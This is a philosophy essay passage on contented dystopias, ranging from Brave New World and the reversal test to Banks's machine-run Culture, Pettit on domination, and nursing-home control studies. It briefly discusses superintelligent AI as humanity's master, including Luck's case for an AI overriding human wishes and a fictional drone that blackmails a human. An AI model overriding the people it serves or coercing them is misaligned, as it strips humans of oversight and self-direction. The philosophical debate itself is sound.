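In a later foreword to the novel, Huxley wrote that the story's most serious defect was that the Savage has only two alternatives, an insane life in Utopia or a primitive one in an Indian village. Someone who rejects Mond's society need not accept village life.

The Savage's argument is less tidy, but one can reconstruct it like this:

1. Some things, such as courage, poetry and goodness, have a worth that does not depend on whether anyone wants them.
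2. People can have these things only if they face danger, temptation and loss.
3. The World State has removed danger, temptation and loss.
4. So its citizens lack something of great worth, however content they are.

In *Brave New World*, Mond and the Savage argue about Edmund, the villain of *King Lear*. Mond says that in their London, Edmund would be sitting in an armchair with his arm round a girl. The Savage thinks this Edmund has been punished as heavily as the one who bleeds to death, because his pleasures have degraded him. Mond replies that he is degraded only by some standard other than the World State's. The Savage answers, quoting Shakespeare, that a thing's value does not depend only on somebody wanting it. Mond protests that this is going rather far but offers no argument against it. Wolf and Taylor have the same disagreement over whether Sisyphus lacks anything once he loves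 his stone.

Mond has a stronger argument against the second premise. He says civilisation has no need of heroism, which he calls a symptom of political inefficiency. We admire a firefighter's courage, but we don't start fires so she can show it. If courage is valuable mainly because there are dangers to face, a society that has removed the dangers may not lose much by lacking courage.

Mond also has a substitute for danger. Once a month every citizen receives a compulsory Violent Passion Surrogate, which floods the body with adrenaline and produces all the physical effects of fear and rage. The Savage answers that he likes the inconveniences this treatment removes. Like people who refuse Nozick's machine, he wants the real thing and not only its effects on him. Mond replies that he is therefore claiming the right to be unhappy, along with the right to grow old and ugly, to have syphilis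 and cancer, to starve, to catch typhoid and to be tortured, and after a long silence the Savage says that he claims all of these rights.

### Low pleasures, adapted desires and missing choices

One explanation of what is wrong with the World State is that its pleasures are low. John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), held that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. One pleasure is higher than another if all or almost all people who know both well prefer it, even though it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any amount of the other. Mill thought such people prefer the pleasures of the intellect, the imagination and the moral feelings. He therefore wrote that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied.

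A few characters in the novel might serve as Mill's judges. Mond prefers *Othello* for himself but thinks most people are better off without it. Helmholtz Watson, a writer of feelies who is tired of having nothing to say, chooses exile in the Falkland Islands because he expects to write better in a bad climate. After years of squalor on the reservation, Linda returns to London and spends the rest of her life on soma. Mill would not count her as a judge, because she never acquired the higher pleasures, but her case shows that hardship doesn't automatically lead to them.

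Suppose informed adults who knew Shakespeare and physics well chose soma and feelies for themselves. Mill judges the quality of a pleasure by what experienced people prefer, so if nearly all of them preferred soma, he would have to count it as the higher pleasure, though not because they chose it freely. Mill replies that people who abandon the higher pleasures have usually lost the capacity for them, which dies easily without use. This is probably true of some people. But if he said it of everyone who disagreed with him, no evidence could count against his ranking.

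Other critics find fault with the citizens' desires. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) discusses the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox has adapted his preferences to his options without noticing. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less, and from manipulation, where somebody else shapes a person's wants. By Elster's distinction, the Deltas are victims of manipulation, although "adaptive preference" in the broader sense covers them too.

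Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes poor women in India who had put up with violence at home, or with malnutrition and dirty water, because they thought that was how things were. Like Sen, Nussbaum concluded that satisfied desires are a poor guide to how well people are doing, and she proposed looking instead at what they are able to do and be. Her list includes health, the use of the imagination and the ability to plan one's own life. An Epsilon who cannot learn to read falls short on this list even if he has no wish to read.

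Mond says that people believe things because they have been conditioned to believe them, an objection that applies to all views of this kind. The Savage also got his values from outside, his taste for self-denial from the reservation and his ideas of love from Shakespeare. So coming from outside can't by itself discredit a desire. It seems better to ask both whether the desire would survive if the person learned where it came from and whether she could give it up if she came to think badly of it, as a pupil can reject a teacher's reasons. The second question is needed, since a desire may survive discovery simply because the conditioning was thorough. Bernard is an expert on sleep-teaching and can say exactly how many repetitions lie behind each of Lenina's slogans, yet he still feels enslaved by his own conditioning.

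If informed adults chose the same contentment, this objection would largely disappear. Nussbaum aims to protect abilities and lets people decide whether to use them, so she could accept adults taking soma every evening, provided they could stop. But no adult's consent could justify what was done to the Epsilons as embryos. Technicians starved their brains of oxygen, which injured them as well as shaping their wants.

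Perhaps, too, nothing is wrong with the citizens' pleasures or desires, and the trouble is only that they could never choose otherwise. Suppose a Beta was taught in her sleep to want exactly what she would have wanted after a good education and long reflection. She would have no reason to revise her desires, but nobody ever gave her a choice. She is like Sen's Natasha, whose bosses ordered her to do what she would have done anyway. Bernard seems to have this in mind when he asks Lenina whether she would like to be free to be happy in her own way, a question she says she doesn't understand.

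This complaint applies to informed adults only after they choose, and only if they can't change their minds. It also applies to their children, who would grow up in a world that others had chosen. It doesn't justify what the Savage does at the hospital. He tells the Deltas that he will make them free whether they want it or not, but he only takes away their soma, and they can't use any of the alternatives.

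### Comfort without Controllers

If people chose this life freely, objections to conditioning and missing choices would lose most of their force. Leon Kass, the bioethicist who chaired George W. Bush's President's Council on Bioethics, thinks this is the case to worry about. In *Brave New Biology* (2002), he argues that people could reach the same debased condition without World Controllers, and without anyone deciding to, because they want health, safety, comfort and long life, and free markets and humane medicine will supply these. Ord has since called a bad future that people want a "desired dystopia". If Kass is right, someone who watches only for despots will miss the danger. But Kass then can't object that the citizens didn't consent, so he has to explain what is wrong with the life itself.

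Russell Blackford's *Who's Afraid of the Brave New World?* (IEET) describes "the Brave New World argument" that cloning and some other biomedical advances will produce an intolerable society, which we must therefore prevent. He thinks individuals and couples are strongly entitled to make such choices for themselves, unless the state is to enforce a religious or semi-religious morality. Steven Pinker's *The Stupidity of Dignity* (The New Republic) argues that biomedical advances could make millions of people better off if they took them up freely. These are good reasons not to ban such advances, but they don't settle whether the resulting lives would be good, because people may be entitled to make choices that are bad for them.

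### Three ways in which struggle might matter

Kass and the Savage both suspect that a life without struggle is a poor one. This suspicion could mean several things, and Mond's list of rights is effective largely because it doesn't distinguish between them.

The claim that struggle is valuable could mean that hardship is good in itself. The Savage comes close to this view when he complains that "nothing costs enough" in London, and at the end of the novel he goes to live alone and whips himself. But suppose that two people write equally good novels with equal effort, and one of them has a toothache all year that teaches her nothing and doesn't affect the book. If hardship were good in itself, the toothache would have made her year better in one respect, which very few people believe.

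More often, people value hardship as a condition of achievement or character. This may be a causal claim that hardship tends to produce patience, skill or sympathy. The Savage tells of young men who had to spend a morning hoeing a girl's garden among biting magic flies before they could marry her. Only one could stand it. If the aim is to have patient husbands, Mond can offer soma, which makes anyone patient in two or three tablets. Drugged calm may not be patience, but if a safer treatment produced real patience, the hardship would no longer be needed to produce it.

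The argument for struggle also has a logical version, in which difficulty is part of the achievement itself. Nobody can be brave without facing danger, and a person who reaches a summit by helicopter hasn't climbed the mountain. No drug can replace this kind of difficulty. But difficulty need not involve suffering, since a person can happily spend a week on a hard proof. People can also choose their difficulties, as they do in games. So this version gives a reason to keep demanding projects, and perhaps some real risks, but not diseases such as cancer.

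Finally, hardship may be a side effect of freedom. People who run their own lives sometimes marry badly, start businesses that fail or elect bad governments. Preventing all of the resulting misery would mean taking these decisions away from them, so one can defend their freedom without thinking the misery is good. On this view, the Savage should have claimed the right to make choices that might leave him unhappy, but rejected the right to catch typhoid, which Mond added, because clean water takes hardly any decisions away from anyone.

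### Nietzsche and Kass against Pearce

Friedrich Nietzsche gave the best-known portrait of people who have stopped struggling. In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* (1883), Zarathustra tries to shame a crowd by describing the "last man". The last men say they have invented happiness. They work a little because it entertains them, and take a little poison for pleasant dreams. They all want the same things, and none of them wants to rule or obey, because both are too much trouble. The crowd shouts that it wants to be like them. No Controller has conditioned the last men, so they are closer to what Kass fears than to the citizens of Huxley's World State.

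In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), Nietzsche values great suffering for its effects rather than for its own sake, crediting its discipline with everything that has raised humanity up. This is the causal claim applied to humanity as a whole. Bernard Reginster, in *The Affirmation of Life* (2006), reads him as valuing the overcoming of resistance, which is closer to the logical claim. On either reading, Nietzsche is mostly concerned with greatness. Someone who cares how ordinary lives go might accept fewer masterpieces in exchange for much less misery, which is the trade Mond defends.

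Kass is more concerned with ordinary lives. According to First Things' *Life, Liberty, and the Defense of Human Dignity*, a review of his 2002 book on bioethics, he thinks that technological enhancement will flatten our souls, and that people who treat health as the greatest good will sacrifice the moral and spiritual goods that give life meaning. This is partly a prediction, which would be true if people became too comfortable to bother with devotion, loyalty and serious work. But better health doesn't obviously have that effect, since a parent who no longer fears diphtheria can still be devoted to her children.

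In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, the philosopher Pearce (1995) defends the opposite programme of using biotechnology to abolish suffering altogether. He argues first that if people are after happiness anyway, it is rational for them to use means that work. His second argument is from negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering has moral priority over increasing happiness. In its strict form, this view has the awkward implication that a world with nobody in it would be better than a very happy world with one headache, because the empty world contains no suffering.

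Pearce thinks soma has given engineered happiness a bad name. In the *False Happiness* section of his critique of Huxley's novel, he calls it naive to expect our descendants' happiness to be shallow, because it will come with new ideas, senses and kinds of selfhood, and they won't merely be drunk or stoned. On his website, HedWeb, he describes a much more ambitious aim than amplifying the brain's pleasure centres, in which people would redesign themselves to fulfil their second-order desires, or desires about what sort of person to become. If that worked, they would differ from the Deltas in the respect that troubled Elster and Nussbaum.

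Pearce also has answers to both versions of the claim about achievement. He questions whether artistic genius needs inner torment under the heading *Philistine*, a fair challenge to the causal version. He can reply to the logical version that he would replace pain with gradients of well-being, so people would feel less wonderful when things went badly and would still have reason to try. Nobody has made a creature like that, and it is hard to say whether it could care about failure as we do.

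Under *Things Go Wrong*, he concludes overall that the case against a society built on engineered bliss rests on obscure metaphysics and questionable ethics. That seems a fair criticism of the Savage, who relies heavily on God and sin. It is less fair to critics like Wolf, who need to claim only that some pursuits are more worthwhile than others.

### The reversal test

Pearce's opponents usually don't want more suffering than there is now, but they object to having much less. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose a way to check whether a position like this comes from status quo bias, which the surveys about Nozick's machine also tried to detect. Their main example is a safe way of raising intelligence, but they say the test also applies to improving emotional well-being. One can also apply it to hardship.

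1. Take the amount of hardship in some fairly prosperous country today, and suppose that someone thinks a reduction would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask her whether an increase would be good. Should dentists use less anaesthetic, for instance, or should more people lose their jobs?
3. If she says no, she believes that the present amount is a local optimum, so that a small change in either direction would make things worse.
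4. A quantity that varies continuously usually has few local optima among its many possible values. It would be a remarkable coincidence if history had stopped at one of them, so she owes an explanation.
5. If she can't give one, we have reason to suspect that she prefers the present amount because it is the present amount.

The Savage passes this test easily, because he would answer yes at the second step. Nietzsche probably would too. Bostrom and Ord say something similar about Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement and seems to think that parents already have too much influence over what their children are like. Kass's council is in a weaker position. Its report *Beyond Therapy* worried that much longer lives might be worth less, and asked whether lifespans had already increased too much. It then said that it would not favour shortening lives, though it did not think the present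 average ideal either. Bostrom and Ord reply that if the council thinks both a longer and a shorter maximum lifespan would be worse, it needs to explain why.

They consider four kinds of explanation that a defender of the status quo could give. One is that evolution has fitted us to the present amount of hardship. This kind of explanation works for the ratio of heart size to body size, but for hardship it would suggest that we are fitted to more than we have now, since our ancestors evolved amid far more hunger, disease and early death than people in rich countries face. Evolution also selects for reproduction, not happiness.

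She might argue that the transition would be disruptive. If people suffered less, they might have to rebuild institutions that exist to help them cope, such as churches and support groups. But most of this disruption would happen only once, while the benefits would last. She might also argue that the change is risky because we don't know what else would disappear along with hardship. Bostrom and Ord answer that there could also be unexpected gains. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans, unable to foresee literature, music or humour. This answer is less reassuring if the change would also remove people's ability to notice a mistake, as Mond's conditioning does.

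The last explanation is that a person without hardship would be somebody else, so removing hardship would not benefit anyone who exists now. Bostrom and Ord point out that children change profoundly as they grow up, and that we don't think this is bad for them.

They add a double reversal test to deal with several of these explanations at once. In a version about hardship, a new virus makes everyone more prone to despair. Doctors develop a permanent treatment that restores people's spirits to their old level, and nearly everyone agrees that they should use it. Years later the virus dies out, and people are about to become more cheerful than they have ever been. Surely the doctors should not spread the virus again to keep despair at its old level. But then it seems that using the treatment would have been good even if there had never been a virus, because the result is the same.

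One reply is that there are different kinds of hardship, and someone might want less illness and poverty but more demanding work. She would then think that the present mixture is wrong, not that the present total is ideal. This reply seems right, and it lets many defenders of struggle pass the test. It also means that they should stop defending hardship in general and say which kinds they want to keep.

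Another reply is that favouring what already exists isn't always a mistake. G. A. Cohen argued in a late essay that we have reason to keep valuable things even when we could replace them with something better. A fishing village might therefore reasonably prefer its own hard way of life to an easier one. But this argument only gives the village a reason to preserve its skills and customs, not the risk of drowning that comes with them.

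The test also concerns only consequences. Bostrom and Ord leave open whether some ways of producing a good result are wrong, and giving babies electric shocks is an obvious candidate. In any case, the test poses little challenge to someone who objects mainly to the Controllers' power, because she would agree that it would be good if they had less.

Bostrom and Ord mention the test's most important limitation in a footnote. The test is less conclusive when a proposed change is very large, because an optimum is more likely to lie somewhere within a wide range than a narrow one. So it is a much stronger argument against people who oppose modest reductions in suffering than against those who oppose abolishing it. A person can consistently think that we should have far less hardship than we do now and that Mond has gone too far.

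Bostrom and Ord also suggest repeating the double reversal, which can help show where someone would stop. Suppose one virus follows another, and after each one people keep the treatment and end up a little less capable of distress. Most of us would probably accept many rounds of this. But many would refuse the round after which a mother would feel nothing when her child died, because they think grief is part of loving someone. That is a reason to keep the capacity for grief, but not a reason to keep the diseases that kill children.

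## Banks's Culture, a free society run by benevolent machines

In a series of novels beginning with *Consider Phlebas* (1987), the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks imagined the Culture, a comfortable society whose most powerful members are machines. Broadly speaking, its rulers stunt nobody's brain, ban no books and let anyone leave. Most of the complaints against Huxley's World State therefore don't apply to it, but people still don't run their own society.

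### How the Culture works

*A few notes on The Culture* (Banks, 1994) describes a civilisation of thirty trillion people, descended from seven or eight humanoid species and spread across the galaxy. Most of them live in artificial habitats, mainly Orbitals, rings about three million kilometres across. Automated factories supply whatever anyone wants, so nobody needs money and work has become a hobby. People live for three and a half to four centuries. They can switch off pain, change sex over about a year, and release drugs from glands in their heads by thinking about it. Minds, artificial intelligences far more capable than any human, control the starships and usually the Orbitals. Drones, about as intelligent as humans, are citizens too.

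The Culture's people have enormous individual agency. Banks says that nothing is compulsory, including death. Some people choose immortality, and others go into storage for a century or more. The Culture has manners instead of laws, and people who behave badly stop being invited to parties. Even a murderer stays free, though a machine called a slap-drone follows him for the rest of his life to prevent another killing. Anyone may leave for another civilisation. Those who leave lose access to the Culture's technology, and Contact, the section that deals with other civilisations, makes sure they don't arrive with too great an advantage over the locals.

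People may also take as many drugs as they like, but drugs have a different role in the Culture from that of soma, which stops Huxley's citizens from noticing that anything is wrong. Banks thinks that if most people in a free society chose to spend most of their time drugged, the society would know that something was wrong with reality, and he hopes it would try to improve that reality.

People have much less control collectively than individually. Anyone may propose a ballot on any issue at any time, and everyone the issue affects, human or machine, has one vote. But a Hub, the machine that runs an Orbital, usually carries out the result, while humans take turns as liaison officers with little to decide. Banks says the levers of power are widely distributed and "very short". On starships, humans rank "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites", although even an arrogant ship will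 pretend to listen if humans suggest a detour to watch a supernova.

This is in tension with Banks's politics. In the same essay he defends economic planning, and says that the planned economies on Earth always lacked the "continual, intimate and decisive participation" of ordinary citizens in setting goals. The Culture's humans can participate continually, but their participation is probably not decisive.

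The best evidence that humans in the Culture sometimes make real decisions comes from its war with the Idirans, a religious empire. Ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight. The minority declared itself neutral, and many of its members never rejoined. The decision was important, and the losers could act on their own view. But machines voted too, and the ships and habitats that left presumably took their Minds with them, so the episode doesn't show that humans could have prevailed if the Minds had disagreed.

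### Humans as minor characters

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, thinks the problem with the Culture is the Minds. In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), he compares the Culture to Narnia. In C. S. Lewis's story, four children fight the White Witch, but the lion Aslan defeats her and could evidently have done so without them. Yudkowsky thinks the plot would make more sense without Aslan. The Culture's humans are in the same position as the children, because the Minds could do anything important better and faster.

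His smaller complaints are that the Culture's games are extremely complicated but have no lasting consequences, that people who want something ask a Mind how to get it, and that people don't seem to get any smarter in four hundred years.

Yudkowsky's test is to imagine having the same health, wealth, lifespan and freedom, either with Minds around or without them. If you would prefer to live without them, they are at best something you put up with to get the rest. An obvious objection is that nobody could remove the Minds and keep everything else, and one reader of the essay added that humans need the Minds for protection from would-be conquerors. Yudkowsky replies that anyone who says this has admitted that the Minds are a necessary evil. That doesn't seem to follow, because the person may have admitted only that the Minds are necessary. They might enjoy living among beings cleverer than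 themselves, as many people enjoy having brilliant friends.

He also doesn't object to superhuman intelligence itself. He would like people to grow into Minds at a pace that suits them, without greater minds competing with them in the meantime. As an alternative, he suggests creating humans who don't feel overshadowed, which comes uncomfortably close to conditioning people to be content.

The metaphor of the main character combines two complaints, one about individual lives and one about human history. Someone who founds a choir on an Orbital can be the main character of her own life as fully as Nora is in her town. But the Minds have displaced humanity as the main character of its own history, and an individual might never notice that loss.

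### Contact and the need to be useful

Banks gives his humans one public purpose, which is Contact's good works in less advanced civilisations. He thinks they would find life slightly empty if they only enjoyed themselves, and these works let them feel useful, if only vicariously. Yudkowsky doubts that this can justify their lives, because Contact might run out of people to rescue and the Minds don't need human help to rescue them.

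In *Why the Culture Wins* (2017), the philosopher Joseph Heath is more suspicious of the Culture. He argues that cultures used to spread largely because they supported strong institutions, as Han culture did in China. Once machines have solved the problems of production and security, no culture is more useful than another, and the winner will be whichever best reproduces itself. The Culture does this through Contact, which interferes in other societies so that the side sharing its values wins. Its members think they are doing the right thing, but to an outsider they are turning every society they meet into another Culture. Heath compares them to the Borg, the *Star Trek* villains who forcibly assimilate everyone.

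Heath also explains why people in the Culture are so keen to spread freedom to others. When everything is optional, people have no fixed basis for choosing one life over another, and hobbies can't give a life meaning because one could stop and nothing would change. Spreading freedom is the one project that still seems serious. Horza, the hero of *Consider Phlebas*, sides with the Idirans, though he isn't one, because their lives have a seriousness he finds lacking in the Culture.

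If Heath is right, the Culture has less self-direction than its votes suggest, because its direction is set by whichever way of life spreads most easily. This would be as true of the Minds as of the humans. Banks disagrees, saying that Contact tries not to turn other civilisations into miniature versions of the Culture. But a character in *Use of Weapons* (1990), whom Heath quotes, suspects that the Culture wants machines to run every civilisation.

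Heath goes further and concludes that the Culture has no purpose except to reproduce itself. This doesn't follow from his account of why the Culture spreads. A medical charity may grow because volunteering makes people feel needed, but its doctors can still be trying to cure their patients. His remark about hobbies also seems too strong. If Nora gave up her choir, the singers would miss it, even on an Orbital.

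### Rules instead of rescue

Yudkowsky suggests how a superior power might help people without taking over. In *Free to Optimize* (2009), he warns that help may be so thorough that what happens to people no longer depends on their choices, or so reliable that they stop making an effort.

He illustrates the first with money. A powerful AI wants you to have at least $1,000,000, predicts that you will earn $999,750 by yourself, and gives you $250. It seems that you made nearly all the money. But if you had been going to do nothing, the AI would have predicted that and given you the whole million. Write *e* for what you earn and *T* for your total. Under the AI's policy,

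T = 1,000,000 whenever e ≤ 1,000,000,

so your work makes no difference to the total. If the AI instead gives you a flat million whatever you do, then

T = 1,000,000 + e,

and every dollar you earn adds a dollar. Yudkowsky concludes that the second AI gives you far more help but interferes less with your life. One could object that the first AI hands over its $250 and leaves, so that if you then stopped working you would have only $250. He answers that the AI chose the sum by predicting your decision, so you cannot hold the sum fixed while imagining a different decision.

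He therefore proposes that a superior power should improve the rules of life and then leave people to plan their own futures under them. The rules would be stable and simple enough to understand, as gravity is. People who want to fly learn how gravity works and build aeroplanes, rather than praying to it for an exception. He compares this to courts that follow precedent, which lets people know what to expect even if a fresh decision might sometimes be better. He offers the proposal as a minimum that any other solution should match.

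Emergencies are hard for a power that never makes exceptions to its rules. It would have to let a child drown unless rescue were one of the rules, as it is for us with ambulances. But people who can count on rescue may become careless. One reader also worried that rules good enough to improve life might be so complicated that only an intelligence could apply them, and people would again live under somebody's judgement.

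The Culture already partly follows the proposal. Its material abundance is like the flat million, because everyone gets it and decides what to make of their own life. Its politics may be more like the first AI. If the Minds would quietly correct any vote they thought disastrous, then human votes don't decide the most important questions, even if the Minds have never had to correct one.

The proposal also leaves open who may change the rules. People could plan their own lives very well under rules they had no power to change. But those rules would differ from gravity, which nobody feels oppressed by, because the power that set them could decide to set different ones.

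### Kind masters

On one old view of freedom, this dependence on another's will makes a person unfree. Philip Pettit, in *Domination and Subordination* (2026), traces the view to ancient Rome, where a slave was unfree however much latitude his master allowed him. Pettit says that someone interferes with your choice by removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it or credibly threatening to do any of these. Someone dominates you if they have the power to interfere more or less at will, whether or not they use it. If your employer could sack you for your political opinions but lets you speak, you speak by permission. Prospect reports that Pettit also uses the example of Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which Torvald denies his wife nothing and doesn't interfere with her choices, but still has power over her.

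The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* adds two cases that challenge the idea that freedom means being left alone. A slave who learns to read his master's moods suffers less interference each year, yet he hardly seems to be getting freer. If an empire largely neglects a colony, the colony's people may face more interference from their own government after independence, but most of us would say independence made them freer.

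The Minds don't always leave people alone. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a drone helps Jernau Gurgeh, a famous games player, to cheat and then blackmails him. Partly to escape the blackmail, he agrees to travel to a cruel empire and play the game its government is based on, and the empire falls. At the end, the reader learns that the drone was working for Special Circumstances, Contact's dirty-tricks section. This is interference by Pettit's definition. Boucher and McAvan argue in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* that Special Circumstances makes authoritarian politics look legitimate by presenting it as an exception.

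Such cases are rare, and the Culture's defenders can point to three protections. One is that citizens may leave whenever they like, and an employee who can easily find another job has less to fear from her boss. But citizens who leave give up the Culture's technology, and Contact reserves the right to interfere with them afterwards, so they remain within the Minds' reach.

Votes would protect the Culture's humans better if the Minds had to obey the results. Pettit gives the example of Andrea, who hands Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on twenty-four hours' notice. Bob can refuse her tonight without dominating her, because he is following her instructions. A Hub that carries out the result of a ballot seems to be in a similar position. But Andrea can get the key back, whereas humans have no evident way to make a Hub comply or to replace it.

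Pettit would discount the Minds' restraint if it came only from good nature, but he allows that social norms and the prospect of ostracism can also keep powerful people from using their power. The Minds do have such norms. In Banks's *Excession* (1996), other ships shun one that reads people's thoughts without permission. Shunning is a real check on any single Mind but a weaker one on the Minds together, since they decide among themselves what to disapprove of. The Culture's people are still in the Minds' power, as servants would have been in the power of aristocrats who shunned anyone who beat his servants.

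So by Pettit's standard the Minds do dominate the humans, though less completely than a master dominates a slave. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit is answering, thinks the more serious wrong is subordination, or being set beneath another person in a hierarchy. As Pettit reads him, a stronger party can apparently end subordination by refusing to use or endorse its power. A Mind that did this might avoid subordinating anyone, if Kolodny's idea applies to machines at all, but it would still dominate the humans by Pettit's standard.

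Some critics think that "non-domination" is just a more obscure term for security against interference. If they are right, and if the Minds' kindness is as dependable as any constitution, the humans have all the freedom worth having. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit answers that we can become safer either by improving our master's character or by reducing his power over us, but only the second makes us freer. This will not persuade someone who doubts that dependence is bad in itself, because it assumes that it is. The colony example is a better argument because it involves a choice between gentle rule by outsiders and more intrusive rule by one's own people.

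Two philosophers have had much the same argument about superintelligent AI. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that a machine able to harm us would leave us unfree even if it never wanted to, just as the pets of kind owners are still pets. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that we shouldn't want to be free of every possible master. He imagines that humanity, rich and corrupted by luxury, decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten it. In one version a friendly AI cannot act against human wishes, and in the other it overrides them and prevents the slaughter. The second future is clearly better, although the AI dominates people in it.

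Luck is probably right that domination can be worth accepting. But his example is about protecting others, so it gives less support to a power that overrules people for their own good. He also grants that their freedom is reduced, and he isn't confident that a real AI would be the right kind of master.

### What a voter has that a Culture citizen lacks

Banks's defenders have a good reply to this, which is that most people today have almost no influence on history either. A voter in a democracy with fifty million voters will almost certainly never decide a national election, and she can't stop a war or choose the country's economic policy. In the Culture she could at least propose a ballot whenever she liked. In a vote of the whole Culture she would have one voice in thirty trillion, a share 600,000 times smaller than at home, but that is because the Culture is so large, not because of the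 Minds.

She has lost her share in the power that voters hold together. At home that share is tiny, but the electorate can dismiss the government, and those in office know it. Sparrow says the ultimate check on any government is that its citizens can overthrow it. The humans of the Culture have nothing like this power over the Minds, so each of them has a tiny share of a much weaker collective power.

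How bad this is depends on the comparison. Well over a billion people live under governments they can't vote out, and they would lose little self-direction by joining the Culture. The Minds are also citizens, not foreign conquerors. If "the people" includes them, the people do direct their own society, and the humans are just its least influential members. A farmer in a democracy may also feel that cleverer people in the capital decide everything, but the farmer's daughter could become one of those people, whereas the Culture's humans don't seem to become Minds. If people could grow into Minds, as Yudkowsky wishes, much of this difference would disappear.

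A person who moved from a democracy to the Culture would give up a one-in-fifty-million share in the power to dismiss a government and get some four centuries of healthy life in return, which is hard to call a bad bargain for her. But suppose a rich man offered every voter a thousand pounds for control of her vote for life. Each might sensibly accept, since one vote hardly ever matters, and once they had all accepted, he would rule the country. We might object only because he would govern badly, and that objection doesn't apply to the Minds. But if we would still object to his rule after forty years of good government, we should probably object to theirs as well.

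## Nursing-home residents given control over small decisions

The Culture's citizens and their kind masters are fictional, but a good nursing home is a real, more modest case that can be studied. The staff cook the meals, arrange the outings and choose the furniture, so a resident may have very little left to decide. In the 1970s, psychologists began testing whether residents would do better if they had more to decide.

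### Two talks and a houseplant

The psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin reported the best-known test in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976). They suspected that old people in institutions are frail partly because they have almost no decisions to make, and that some of this frailty might therefore be reversible. According to Harvard Magazine's *Mindfulness* (2010), nearly every introductory psychology course in the United States teaches their work.

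Langer and Rodin studied 91 residents of a nursing home in Hamden, Connecticut, aged 65 to 90, excluding people who were bedridden or could not communicate. The World Database of Happiness's *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* records that they picked two floors with similar residents and randomly assigned a treatment to each. The 47 residents on the fourth floor got more responsibility, and the 44 on the second floor were the comparison group.

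The home offered residents on both floors a plant and a film, and its administrator gave a friendly talk in each floor's lounge. The administrator told the fourth-floor residents that they should decide how to arrange their rooms, where to see their friends and how to spend their time, and that they should speak up if they wanted something changed. They could choose whether to have a plant, and which one, and would look after it themselves. They could also choose which of two evenings to see the film. The administrator told the second-floor residents that the staff were responsible for making the home a place they could be happy in. A nurse handed each of them a plant, which the nurses would water, and the staff would tell them which evening to see the film.

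Residents answered questions about how happy and active they felt, one week before the meeting and again three weeks after it. An interviewer rated how alert they seemed. Nurses, who did not know the purpose of the study, rated the residents' mood and recorded how they spent their time. Langer and Rodin also counted how many residents came to the film and how many entered a competition to guess the number of jelly beans in a jar.

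The fourth-floor residents improved more in alertness, active participation and general well-being than the second-floor residents. The nurses' ratings differed most. Nurses judged that 93% of the fourth-floor residents they rated had improved overall, compared with 21% on the second floor. Ten people from the fourth floor entered the jelly-bean competition, and one from the second. The residents' own reports of happiness changed much less. In the World Database of Happiness figures, the fourth-floor average rose from 6.31 to 6.65 and the second-floor average fell from 5.99 to 5.84. The fourth floor therefore gained about half a point relative to the second, on a scale of at most ten, and had been slightly happier to begin with.

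These happiness figures come from only 45 people, because about half the residents did not answer. This probably explains why some critics describe a study of 45 participants and others a study of 91.

### The deaths and the correction

Rodin and Langer returned eighteen months later and published a follow-up in 1977. Nurses still gave the surviving fourth-floor residents better ratings, but the study became famous for the difference in death rates. Seven of the 47 fourth-floor residents had died (15%), compared with 13 of the 44 on the second floor (30%), so the talk and the houseplant appeared to have halved mortality.

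In 1978 the researchers corrected a statistical error in the original paper, which had given the difference in deaths a z-score of 3.14 instead of 1.73. A z-score compares the size of a difference with the differences that chance usually produces. If the treatment had no effect, chance would produce a z-score of 3.14 or more in about 2 of every 1,000 studies, and one of 1.73 or more in about 80. Hall quotes the correction in *Hotels and houseplants*, an article for The Skeptic. In the correction, the researchers accepted that the result was "only marginally significant" and that readers should interpret it more cautiously. Hall reports that other papers have cited the study over 900 times and the correction possibly as few as three.

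Hall's conclusion that there was no true effect on mortality is too strong in the other direction. Chance would produce a result like this one time in twelve, so it is weak evidence that the talk saved lives, but it isn't evidence that the talk had no effect. The numbers are too small to settle the question. If two more people had died on the fourth floor and two fewer on the second, the totals would have been nine and eleven, and the difference would probably have attracted no attention.

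### Visits that ended

In a 1976 study, the psychologist Richard Schulz tested a different benefit, visits from college students. He randomly assigned 40 residents of a retirement home individually to four groups of ten. For about two months, residents in the first group decided how often a student came and how long the student stayed. The second group got the same amount of visiting and knew the times in advance but couldn't change them. The third group got the same amount without notice, and the fourth got no visits.

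By the end, residents in the control and prediction groups were healthier, happier and more active than the rest, but the control group did no better than the prediction group. The benefit Langer and Rodin found may therefore also have come from knowing what was coming rather than from choosing. Control nearly always brings predictability, since a person who sets the time of a visit also knows when it will happen. If predictability is what helps, considerate staff could provide it with a reliable timetable, without giving up any power. But with ten people in each group, Schulz could easily have missed a moderate advantage of control.

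Schulz and Barbara Hanusa checked on the residents again 24, 30 and 42 months after the study. The control and prediction groups had lost their gains and declined sharply in health and zest for life, while the residents who had been surprised or left alone had stayed fairly stable.

The follow-up is a warning about withdrawing a dependable benefit, and control may be only one example. The groups that declined had all lost something pleasant that they could count on. The prediction group was among them, though its members had never controlled anything, so the decline does not specifically show that giving people control and then removing it is worse than never giving it. Simply missing the students does not explain the decline either, because the surprise group also lost its visitors and did not decline.

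Schulz and Hanusa suggested that Langer and Rodin's residents kept their gains because the administrator's talk had encouraged them to see themselves as capable people, which they could go on believing after the researchers left. Schulz's residents, by contrast, controlled only one thing, which depended on the students. This explanation is plausible, but a simpler difference is that Langer and Rodin's fourth-floor residents kept their choices.

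If losing control hurts people who are used to having it, people who lived through a change to a comfortable, managed world might suffer in a way their grandchildren would not. The grandchildren's contentment would show only that the pain of losing control had passed, and they might still be missing something they had never had.

### Floors, nurses and talks

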